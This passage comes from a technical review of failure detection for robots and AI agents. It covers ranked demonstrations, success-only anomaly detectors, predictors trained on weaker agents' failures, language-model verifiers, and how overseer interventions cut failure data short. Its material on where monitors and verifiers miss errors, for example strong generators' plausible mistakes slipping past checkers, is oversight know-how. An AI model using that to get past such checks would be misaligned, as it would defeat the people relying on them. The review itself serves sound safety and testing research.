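Running every altered sequence is the part of CureWM that takes the most work, and simply assuming that altered demonstrations fail would take much less. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this assumption by labelling all 822 altered runs as failures. About 71 per cent of the labels were wrong, because 580 of the runs had succeeded.

With the wrong labels, the model missed 57.9 per cent of new failures, up from 30.2, and the gap in value fell from 0.282 to 0.103. On the failures in its training data, it missed only 10.3 per cent, compared with 16.9, so a comparison based only on those misses would have favoured it. But it had also learned to give successful actions an average value of 0.147, so it would have raised alarms on most of them.

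Even so, a gap of 0.103 is much larger than the baseline's 0.003. The wrong labels all erred in the same direction, as the false mismatch labels did in Catcher. Real failures and unaltered successes were always labeled correctly, so the model evidently still had something to learn from.

### Ranking flawed demonstrations

The idea of learning from the difference between better and worse behaviour is older than world models. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from flawed demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward for each situation so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two demonstrations, the model's probability that B is better is

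e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

and training raises this probability for every pair in which B has the higher rank. An agent that then maximises the learned reward can outperform the best demonstration. If all the demonstrations were equally good, there would be nothing to rank.

D-REX, a successor from the same year, needs no human ranking. It trains an agent to imitate the demonstrations, adds more and more random noise to the agent's actions, and ranks the noisier runs lower. This assumes only that noise makes runs worse on average, which is a weaker assumption than that every altered run is a failure. Both methods were meant for training agents, but a reward that ranks runs correctly could also be used to detect bad ones.

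In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) used the contrast between good and bad behaviour to detect failures. They trained a discriminator, a model that tells a human expert's actions from the agent's, and had it score each step of the agent's run between 0 and 1. If the score stayed below 0.5 for a certain number of steps in a row, the robot stopped and asked the expert whether it was about to fail. The required number went up by one after a false alarm and down by three after a missed failure, because a missed failure was worse than a false alarm.

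In three simulated tasks, the discriminator predicted failures better than chance in most cases. But it did not reliably improve with more data, and it did not consistently beat a method that used only the expert's data to train ten copies of the agent and raised an alarm when they disagreed. One likely reason is that the discriminator learns to tell the agent's actions from the expert's, rather than acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Everything the agent did counted as non-expert, including its good actions, except for the last step of successful runs. Mismatch labels have the same weakness. The alarms also came late, because the method needed 30 to 50 low scores in a row, in runs of 70 or 80 steps, to be right more often than not.

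*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons on a much larger scale. Its reward model learned from more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. For successful runs, the model learned to predict how far the task had progressed. Progress in a failed run is hard to judge, so for those the model only had to learn that a successful run of the same task was better. It also compared normal videos with partly reversed ones, and videos that matched an instruction with videos that didn't.

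Liang and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time in an experiment on simulated tasks. They measured the difference between the final rewards of successful and failed runs, and how well the model ranked runs of the same task (Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance).

| Training | Difference in reward | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only, 1,709 successes | 0.11 | 0.63 |
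| Progress and comparisons, same successes | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus 1,929 failures | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Comparisons helped even without real failures, and adding failures helped more. But adding failures also more than doubled the amount of data, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Since ROBOMETER only sees videos, it compares whole runs, not actions in the same situation. Its improvement is evidence that learning from bad runs helps, but not evidence for the narrower mechanism in the proposition.

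Liang and colleagues also used ROBOMETER to detect failures in 100 runs of a real robot, 70 of which had failed. Its average F1-score was 0.81, ahead of 0.74 for the next best model. The score probably measures how well a model finds successes, because another model often flagged runs as failures and yet scored zero on five of the seven tasks, which would be impossible if those alarms had counted as correct. On that reading, 0.81 is a good result, since accepting every run would score only 0.46. If the score instead measures how well a model finds failures, 0.81 is unimpressive, because flagging every run would score 0.82.

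### Detectors trained on successes alone

Failure detectors can work without contrast. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used only successful runs to build several detectors under the name FAIL-Detect. The detectors worked fairly well.

These detectors measure how unusual a run looks. The most reliable one trains a neural network to turn observations from successful runs into random noise of a known size. An unfamiliar observation comes out larger than that, and its size is the score. A technique called conformal prediction then sets the alarm threshold using a separate set of successful runs. The threshold at each time step is the average score of those runs plus a margin, which is wide enough that a new successful run has a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, of staying below the threshold from start to finish.

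Xu, Nguyen and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly not flagged, and chance is 50 per cent. Both figures average the scores of the best detector for each case, so anyone who had to choose one detector in advance would do somewhat worse.

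The best detector uses only observations, not the robot's planned actions. This works because the effects of a bad action soon become visible. In one task, the score jumped when a part slipped out of the gripper. The detector's success doesn't contradict the proposition, because contrast between actions matters for judging an action before the robot takes it, and noticing afterwards that something has gone wrong is an easier problem.

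The approach depends on successful runs looking alike, so that an unusual run is probably a failure. When Xu, Nguyen and colleagues gave a robot a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula, or a towel in a new colour, thresholds set using familiar runs flagged most runs as failures, at times including nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds set using successful runs in the new setting worked better, but this requires collecting such runs for every new setting. In simulation, moving the camera by 10 centimetres did not cause this problem.

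Robots that perform many tasks make this harder, since a new task looks unusual even when it is going well. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from both successful and failed runs, using the internal activity of the model that controls the robot. On simulated tasks missing from its training data, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78, while FAIL-Detect's best score had 0.71. On familiar tasks, the difference was small (0.81 to 0.82 against 0.80). This comparison doesn't isolate the value of training on failed runs, because the researchers adapted FAIL-Detect's score to use them as well. But it suggests that measuring how unusual a run looks generalizes poorly to new tasks.

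*FailBench* (2026) reports that most detectors that monitor the robot's control model still set their thresholds from successful runs alone, and SAFE does too, although it trains on failures. Such a threshold limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed failures. Agia notes that guarantees for detection would require both successful and failed runs. Tian and colleagues make the same point about reward models, since without data from bad runs, a reward model can't learn how often it wrongly approves one.

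### What the failures do to the agent

Training data with more failures can improve a detector while making an agent worse. Xu, Hu and colleagues saw this in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with a model that both predicts outcomes and controls the robot. After they trained the model on altered runs of grasping tasks, its AUROC for detecting failures with drawers and doors rose from 0.634 to 0.674. But the robot opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23 of 30, down from 30.

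Adding altered runs with drawers and doors raised the AUROC to 0.839, and the robot's successes rose back to 25 and 26 out of 30, still fewer than at the start. Part of the harm came from training the robot to reproduce the failed actions. When Xu, Hu and colleagues used the failed grasping runs to train the model to predict outcomes but not to imitate the actions, the robot closed the door in all 30 attempts and opened the drawer in 20. However, the difference in value between original and altered actions shrank by more than half.

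Xie and colleagues found a similar cost for agents with no detector attached. They trained two robot control models, π0.5 and DM0.5-MEM, on successful runs alone or on successful and failed runs together. In the mixed data, each instruction carried a note saying whether the run had succeeded or failed, and at test time the note always said "success". The idea was that the model would learn from failures what to avoid. These are the numbers of task instances that the models solved within three attempts:

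| Model | New instances (of 31), successes only | With failures | Training instances (of 62), successes only | With failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 steps | 5 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| π0.5, 50,000 steps | 7 | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 | 14 | 6 |

On first attempts, adding failures also lowered five of the six counts, and the sixth rose only from 2 to 3. Total training was fixed, so every failed run replaced a successful one, and Xie and colleagues could not tell whether the failures did any damage. The note is also crude, because it marks a whole run as a failure even if only one action in it was bad. Xie and colleagues did not train a detector on these runs, so the failures might still have helped to predict when the agents would fail, even if they made the agents worse.

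## Learning from weaker agents that fail more often

Better agents produce fewer failures for training a detector. Xu, Hu and colleagues had to run their robot agent 8,000 times to collect 238 failures, and an agent that people would trust on a public road should fail far less often. Weaker agents fail more often, so their failures can make up the shortage.

The imperfection here lies in the agents that supply the data, not in the judge. A simulator records whether a robot fell over, and it does so just as accurately for a clumsy robot as for a skilled one. These experiments therefore isolate one mechanism, the supply of failures, without the false labels that complicate the Catcher result. (Catcher's poorly trained agent was itself the agent whose failures the detector had to predict. Here the detector learns from weak agents and then has to predict the failures of a strong one.)

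### The arithmetic of rare failures

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode (one complete attempt at its task), random testing takes 1/p episodes on average to find a failure. The chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small, which is about 37 per cent after 1/p episodes and 5 per cent after 3/p. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car maker for whom one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95 per cent confident that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a crash.

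One of the test agents controls a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. After training for almost 300,000 episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes of random testing would have had a 7 per cent chance of finding no falls. Collecting 100 falls to train a predictor would have taken about 11 million episodes.

### Earlier versions of the same agent

Uesato and colleagues avoid this cost with what they call a continuation approach:

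1. While the agent trains, record the starting condition x of every episode (the humanoid's pose, or the shape of the track for a driving agent) and whether the agent failed. Also record a description θ of the agent at that moment, consisting of how far its training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to its actions.
2. Discard the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often.
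3. Train a neural network f(x, θ) on the remaining episodes to predict the probability of failure.
4. Set θ to describe the finished agent, and use f to score new starting conditions.

The training log already exists, so the predictor needs no extra episodes.

A simplified example shows how much this can save. Suppose that the true probability of failure is a product,

f*(x, θ) = g(x)·h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of the starting condition and h(θ) is how prone the agent is to fail. Let θ₁ be a weak agent and θ₂ a strong one, and let r = h(θ₁)/h(θ₂). If learning g takes a fixed number of failures, the predictor learns it r times faster from the weak agent. With a weak agent that falls once in 110 episodes, r would be 1,000 for the humanoid, and 100 falls would take 11,000 episodes instead of 11 million.

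The weak agent's failures provide little information about h(θ₂), the strong agent's overall tendency to fail. But an error in h multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so their ranking and the AUROC don't change. Uesato and colleagues note that their predictor typically overestimates the probability of failure because it learned from weaker agents. With a fixed threshold, it would therefore raise too many alarms, which is the opposite of the error in Catcher.

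### Finding a failure

To choose a test, the method draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent on the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues compared it with random testing and with a simple alternative, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. They tested five agents in each of two simulators. These are the median numbers of episodes needed to find a failure, with the range in brackets:

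| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying old failures | no usable cases | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Saving over random testing | 198 times (65–250) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

The time savings are smaller because the predictor takes time to train. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, but training the predictor added 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster. For driving, it was 27 times faster.

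Replay did much worse than the predictor, so the predictor must have learned more than a list of bad poses. One humanoid agent had learned to cope with every recorded pose that had once made it fall, but it still fell from other poses. Replay found no failures for that agent, and the researchers had to go back to random testing.

However, finding one failure is a lenient test, because a predictor that can detect only one of the final agent's weaknesses could pass.

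### Estimating the failure rate

Estimating how often the agent fails requires the predictor to find every common type of failure. Difficult test cases exaggerate the failure rate, so Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which gives each test a weight. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the tests. Let c_t be 1 if the agent fails test t and 0 if it succeeds. The estimate from n tests is

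P̂ = (1/n) Σ_t [p(x_t)/q(x_t)]·c_t.

For example, suppose a delivery robot starts 1 per cent of its journeys on ice, fails on a tenth of those, and never fails elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A thousand random tests would include about ten icy starts and one failure. If half the tests start on ice instead, about 50 tests end in failure. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is still 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1 per cent, but it is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

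The estimate is unbiased for any q that gives some probability to every starting condition where the agent can fail. Its variance depends on Σ p(x)²·f*(x)/q(x), and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√f*(x). If two starting conditions are equally common in normal use but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, that one should therefore appear in the tests ten times as often. Since f* is unknown, the method uses the learned f instead. A poor f makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as f is never zero where the agent can fail.

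Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time. For driving, it took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing, or 34 times as many.

These results are stronger evidence than the search results that the weak agents failed in the same ways as the strong one. If the predictor had scored a common type of failure near zero, the tests would rarely have included it, and the estimates would have varied widely because each such failure would have carried a very large weight. An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most runs if it depends on such rare cases. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel as a safeguard, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

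The researchers also ranked 50 versions of the humanoid agent by estimated failure rate. After 500,000 random tests, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not distinguish between them. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select on average. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, so earlier versions were not always weaker.

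Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same estimator to language models but create the weaker agent on purpose. They make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how probable it is under the original model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

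Such failures are easy to miss. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer the original can. If it differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by using the unsafe version to write only the beginning of an answer. Their method estimates a failure rate and doesn't train a detector. It also uses another language model to classify answers as harmful or not, so that model's mistakes affect the estimate.

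### Do old failures still predict new ones?

The continuation approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach would not be enough if the final agent's failures looked nothing like the earlier ones.

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) relied on the same assumption. They trained a classifier on failures from the training log, then altered starting conditions step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. Their method found 50 per cent more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method of picking the best of many random candidates.

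Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *DreamTest* by rerunning the final agent on starting conditions from the log. Their predictor learns from the log how episodes unfold, simulates the episode that would follow from a new starting condition, and estimates whether that episode ends in failure. They measured its AUROC on held-out starting conditions against both the logged outcomes and the final agent's outcomes.

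| Task | Failure rate, log → final agent | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | AUROC, log → final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 2.6% → 1.4% | 71 | 20 | 0.832 → 0.817 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 7.0% → 6.6% | 439 | 406 | 0.806 → 0.802 |
| Driving from camera images | 11.5% → 12.8% | 227 | 291 | 0.830 → 0.829 |

When the final agent retried the recorded failures, it succeeded on about 60 per cent of them in the first two tasks and nearly 40 per cent in the third. Even so, the predictor ranked the final agent's failures almost as well as the recorded ones. It had evidently learned what makes a starting condition difficult, and this changed less than the list of individual failures.

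This test is limited, though. In two of the three tasks, the agents in the log failed about as often as the final agent, so they were hardly weaker. Each starting condition also had only one new run, so some outcomes may have changed by chance. Parking is the most informative task because the failure rate fell by almost half, but a ratio of about 2 is far below the 1,000 in the humanoid example.

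The predictor was still useful for finding new failures. In Parking, the best search guided by ten copies of it found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 tests, compared with 0.5 for random testing. Xu, Wang and colleagues didn't count exact repeats of recorded failures as new. In one driving experiment, a search that started from recorded failures produced 36.8 failures on average, but 33 of them were repeats. The researchers suspect that the predictor was so precise about the area around each known crash that the search never left it. Some less accurate predictors found more new failures with the same search, possibly because their errors pushed it elsewhere.

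### Wrong answers from weak and strong language models

All these predictors score the starting condition before the agent acts. A verifier for a language model instead has to identify what is wrong with a finished answer. Weak models' errors may be a poor guide to strong models' errors, even if both fail on the same problems.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and verifiers, in every combination. They used 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on general knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then accepted or rejected an answer without seeing the correct one.

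Verifiers rejected fewer wrong answers as the generators became stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer, so the stronger models' errors did not simply come from harder problems. Verifiers recognised correct answers slightly more often when the generators were stronger. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects, for nearly all the verifiers, and when the researchers added a model with 235 billion parameters.

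Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes the generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other surface errors that a verifier can spot without solving the problem. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the answer looks sound. A separate language model that checked the answers for surface errors found fewer in those from stronger generators.

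This contradicts the product g(x)·h(θ), which assumes that a stronger agent fails less often but in the same way. The product may still hold roughly for the difficulty of whole tasks. Weak models' failures can show which problems are hard, as can Shi and Assunção's score based on other models' failures, but they reveal much less about what a strong model's wrong answer looks like.

The study doesn't directly test the continuation approach, because Zhou and colleagues prompted general language models to act as verifiers without training them on weak generators' answers. A verifier trained on surface errors might do even worse on strong generators, or it might learn something about reasoning that carries over to them.

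In deployment, a weaker agent can make up for failing more often if its errors are easier to recognise. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B initially had a success rate 10.3 percentage points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

### Verifiers trained on earlier outputs

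In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to the continuation approach by training verifiers on answers recorded while a mathematics model was learning. A small language model compared each answer with a correct solution and wrote a critique ending in a verdict. The researchers kept only the critiques with correct verdicts, fine-tuned the verifiers on them, and then improved the verifiers with reinforcement learning.

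At test time, the mathematics model gave 16 answers to each problem, and the verifier's scores weighted the vote among them. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised accuracy from 55.7 to 58.2 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 61.8 to 63.0 per cent for one with 7 billion.

The verifier helped more when the system could decline to answer. Yang and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and none for declining, subtracted one for a wrong answer, and scaled the average to a maximum of 100. The smaller system scored 32.7 with their verifier and 17.6 with the best verifier from other researchers. The larger system scored 31.3 and 27.4 with the two verifiers, respectively.

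The researchers trained no comparison verifier on the finished model's answers alone, so these gains can't be credited solely to the earlier answers. Too many failures can also be harmful. When about 75 per cent of the examples in reinforcement learning were wrong answers, the verifier learned to reject almost everything. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers solved the problem.

It is easier to measure how well a verifier detects unfamiliar errors. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a verifier that rejected 91 per cent of wrong programs made in the same ways as its training examples. It rejected 84 per cent of those made in ways left out of training, 79 per cent of those from a generator left out of training, and 74 per cent of wrong repairs written by independent systems. It also accepted 78 per cent of correct alternatives on that last group of tasks, so it was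 not simply rejecting everything. The decline from 91 to 74 per cent is much smaller than the one Zhou and colleagues found, but it reflects a change in the source of the errors, which did not necessarily come from a stronger agent.

Verifiers also seem to become less accurate when the agent keeps learning and they do not. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and cite a case in which a model that scores individual reasoning steps became less accurate as the agent's reinforcement learning continued. They caution that most published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, whereas an agent in training keeps producing new answers.

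The obvious remedy is to retrain the verifier on the current agent's outputs, but those outputs still have to be labelled correctly. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators, the verifier labelled the new training examples itself. Its agreement with outside judges recovered briefly after each of five rounds of retraining, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19. The labels were unreliable, which is a different problem from a shortage of failures. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a more demanding approach that alternates between training a verifier and a generator of mathematical proofs, and uses more computation for labelling as the proofs become harder to check.

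Even correct labels are not enough if the current agent no longer makes a certain mistake. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks with two requirements, such as putting an answer in the right format and getting it right. Suppose a verifier checks only the format, but its developers test it against overall success. If q is the share of failed answers whose format is correct, then

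measured AUROC = (1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross.

A_own measures how well the verifier separates successes from format failures, and A_cross measures how well it separates successes from failures with the right format. A perfect format checker has A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5, so its measured AUROC is 1 − q/2. As the agent masters the format, q approaches 1 and the perfect checker appears no better than chance.

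On a set of school mathematics problems, training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42 to 98 per cent. The measured AUROC of a learned format checker fell from 0.92 to 0.51, even though its A_own was still 0.995. The AUROC fell because there were hardly any format failures left to test the checker on, not because the checker had become worse.

Developers who respond to the low score by retraining on current outputs can make the verifier worse, because those outputs no longer include format failures. In another of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, retraining made a verifier worse at recognising failures that the current agent rarely produced, including in outputs from a generator it had not seen before. Keeping examples of those failures in the training data prevented this. An older, weaker agent's mistakes can therefore remain useful after the current agent has stopped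 making them, since a later version or a different agent may make them again.

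## What is lost when an overseer stops failures early

Even a weak agent produces few complete failures if an attentive overseer stops it at the first sign of trouble. Each recording ends before the failure has unfolded, so a detector trained on these recordings has no examples of most of what failure looks like. A slower overseer leaves longer recordings, which might produce a better detector.

### The missing part of the recording

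Suppose a robot putting a lid on a pot loses its grip after 18 seconds. This is the onset of the failure, the moment the attempt starts to go wrong. An operator notices and stops the robot at 20 seconds. Otherwise, it would have groped for the lid until the time limit at 50 seconds.

| Part of the attempt | Time | Training data with the operator | Training data without the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
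| Before the onset | 0–18 s | None (looks like a success) | None (looks like a success) |
| Onset to intervention | 18–20 s | 2 s of failure | 2 s of failure |
| After the intervention | 20–50 s | None (never happens) | 30 s of failure |
| Share of the recording after the onset | | 10% | 64% |

When an overseer stops an attempt before it fails, statisticians call the record right-censored. Let Y be the time at which the attempt would fail and C the time at which the overseer steps in. The record shows only the earlier time, min(Y, C), and whether it was Y or C. Ausset and Clémençon (2019), in *Empirical Risk Minimization under Random Censorship*, warn that ignoring the censoring can make failures seem to occur much earlier than they would. If the detector's designers instead count every stopped attempt as a success, failures look too rare.

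Medicine has the same problem. Doctors treat the patients who seem most ill, which prevents some of the bad outcomes that a risk score would have learned from. Dyagilev and Saria (2015) point out in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* that such scores generalise poorly when doctors change how they treat people. A failure detector could likewise stop working when a different operator takes over.

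A common correction gives extra weight to complete records to make up for similar records that were cut short. *Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014), which applies this correction to heart disease, notes that the method assumes the time of censoring is independent of the time of the event. An attentive overseer violates this assumption by stepping in because a failure is near.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts would fail, and that the overseer stops 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 that would succeed. The 820 attempts that run to the end include 10 failures, so the failure rate appears to be 1.2 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent. Weighting every complete record by 1,000/820 to make up for the stopped attempts doesn't change that rate. Weights that depend on the situation can do better, but if the overseer always steps in at the kerb, there are no complete records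 from the kerb to weight.

### Corrections in Catcher

The blind-spot study also tested corrections. In Catcher, the overseer was again a program, and it replaced each unacceptable move with the best one. With a strict overseer, which accepted only the best move, the detector's F1-score was 0.478 on seen observations and 0.461 on unseen ones. With a lenient overseer, which replaced only very dangerous moves, the scores were 0.636 and 0.520.

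Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that the strict overseer redirected the agent whenever it deviated from the best route. The agent therefore saw much the same situations as in a demonstration, and the scores were almost the same. The lenient overseer let the agent get closer to bad fruits before stepping in.

This comparison is confounded because the cutoff determines both when the overseer steps in and which observations count as blind spots. F1-scores were lower under the lenient cutoff than under the strict one for demonstrations and randomly chosen situations, and higher only for corrections. This makes it more likely that the lenient overseer's data were better, but no experiment changed when the overseer stepped in while keeping the blind spots the same.

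Even the lenient overseer steered the agent away before it reached the most dangerous positions. In deployment, the agent sometimes started close to a bad fruit, where the detector had no data, and did not know to move away. To see how much the missing data mattered, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent play uncorrected while the overseer only labelled its moves. An agent that used the resulting detector earned much more. They call this way of collecting data unsafe and infeasible outside a simulation, so they looked for a substitute:

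1. Collect corrections as usual, with the overseer steering the agent away from danger.
2. Use these data to estimate a transition model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and move.
3. Wherever the overseer objected, predict where the agent would have gone if it had carried on.
4. Label the predicted observations for the next few steps as unacceptable too, and train the detector on all the labels.

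Suppose the overseer objects when the paddle is three columns from a bad fruit. The model predicts that the paddle would have moved to two columns away, then one, then directly underneath. All three positions get a label, although the agent never visited them.

In Catcher, this earned the agent about as much reward as uncorrected play. In Flappy Bird, the agent earned much less reward with ordinary corrections than an agent that always asked for help, and spreading the labels forward narrowed the gap.

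Ramakrishnan and colleagues judged both remedies by reward, not by F1-score or AUROC. Since requests for help carry no penalty in these games, some of the gain may come from extra caution. They acknowledge that the method can label safe observations as unacceptable, and consider this tolerable if it is rare. Such errors could cause problems in practice, because a single direct objection normally counts as proof of a blind spot, and a wrong prediction would count the same way.

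The transition model also has to predict what the agent's move would do in the situations where the overseer replaced it. This is easy in Catcher, where the paddle moves the same way everywhere. It would be harder with a car that the overseer always slows down before it reaches ice.

### Two seconds of failure on a real robot

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes a detector that read the internal activity of the model controlling a robot arm. The physical robot failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after the failure began, so only 9 to 14 per cent of its frames showed the failure. In simulation, failed attempts ran to the time limit, and 64 to 66 per cent of their frames came after the failure began.

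The detector's AUROC was 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups. Both confidence intervals included 0.5, so the detector may have been no better than chance. The researchers trained detectors on equally few simulated attempts to test whether the small number of attempts explained the low scores. The median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. Training the robot's detector on 6, 10 or 14 attempts made no clear difference. They conclude that the robot's detector did badly because its recordings contained so little of each failure.

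The two settings differ in other ways, however:

- The robot used a control model called π0.5, while the simulated comparison used OpenVLA. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because a detector for π0.5 in simulation had an AUROC of 0.991, though with far more data.
- The tasks were different, and the robot had a hand with six joints.
- The simulator knew exactly where every object was, while the robot's labels came from joint sensors and camera images.
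- The simulated test reduced only the number of attempts used to train the detector. The internal features that it read still came from the full set of simulated data.

The early stops also shortened the test recordings, so the detector had far less time to identify a failure on the robot than in simulation. The low AUROC on the robot could therefore come from too little failure data in training, in testing, or both. Cutting off the simulated failures two seconds after onset would help separate these explanations, but the researchers report no such test.

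Short recordings still had some use. The best detector that the researchers had specified in advance caught 8 of the 11 stove failures and raised one false alarm in eight successes. On the cups, the best one caught all six failures with the second cup but missed all four with the first. Those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state that the detector had learned to recognise.

Stopping early also makes it hard to measure whether an alarm would have come in time. *PREFAIL* (2026) counts an alarm as correct only if it comes before the last moment at which stepping in would still work. *EgoOddball* (2026) requires the alarm to leave enough time to react before the failure, and does not accept the end of the recording as a substitute for the time of failure. If an operator ends the attempt, nobody knows when either moment would have come. The stove detector typically raised its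 alarm two seconds before the operator stepped in, but that doesn't show how much time remained.

### Interventions as labels

An intervention hides the rest of a failure but marks where somebody thought it had begun. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) used this signal to train a failure detector for two robot arms that make sandwiches. The operator could take over, fix the problem and hand control back, so one attempt could contain several mistakes. The data included 333 takeovers in 134 attempts.

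A takeover starts some time after the mistake that caused it. Sa and colleagues therefore marked each failure as beginning 1.5 seconds before the takeover, and left the preceding 3.5 seconds out of this part of the training because nobody could tell which side of the onset they were on. They then compared a detector trained on hand-labelled mistakes with one that also learned from takeovers:

| | Hand labels only | Hand labels and takeovers |
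|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator reacted | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

(Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds.) Both detectors raised false alarms on 5 per cent of normal frames.

This is a large improvement, but the test labels also came from takeovers. Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure agreement with the operator, not with an independent definition of failure. A mistake that the operator overlooked would count as normal behaviour. The detector may be good enough to relieve an operator of constant watching but unable to find failures that the operator misses.

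An intervention does not prove that there was a failure. *Body and Soul* (2026) compares a robot controller's performance on the same scenes with and without a supervising model called Astra, which shows how the controller does when nobody intervenes. The controller failed in 85 scenes on its own, and Astra's supervision rescued 37 of them. With supervision, however, the controller also failed in 11 scenes that it had solved alone, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In one possible false alarm, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using. A detector that treated every intervention as a failure would learn these errors too.

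*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) combines takeover data with a model that predicts what would happen next, which a takeover prevents us from observing. A classifier treats the moments just before a takeover as examples of failure, and distinguishes them from normal operation and from the takeover itself. In deployment, the predictive model generates 200 possible continuations of 10 steps each, and the classifier scores them. The robot requests help if at least 5 of the last 10 steps look like failures, or if the situation is too unlike the human demonstrations.

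In four tasks, two of them on real robots, the overlap between the detector's alarms and the failures people marked was 0.21 to 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. Three other methods had overlaps of 0.04 to 0.20. Liu and colleagues built a better detector without letting robots complete their failures, though its overlap was still far below 1. Like the label-spreading method in Catcher, their method depends on predicting what would have happened if the overseer had not stepped in.

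### Learning from the decision not to step in

An overseer also gives information by watching without intervening. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) used this information to train a small model car. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad and all earlier steps as good enough. The car learned a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, which was meant to be at or below a fixed threshold B for good-enough actions and above B for bad ones. It also learned to imitate what the expert did after taking over.

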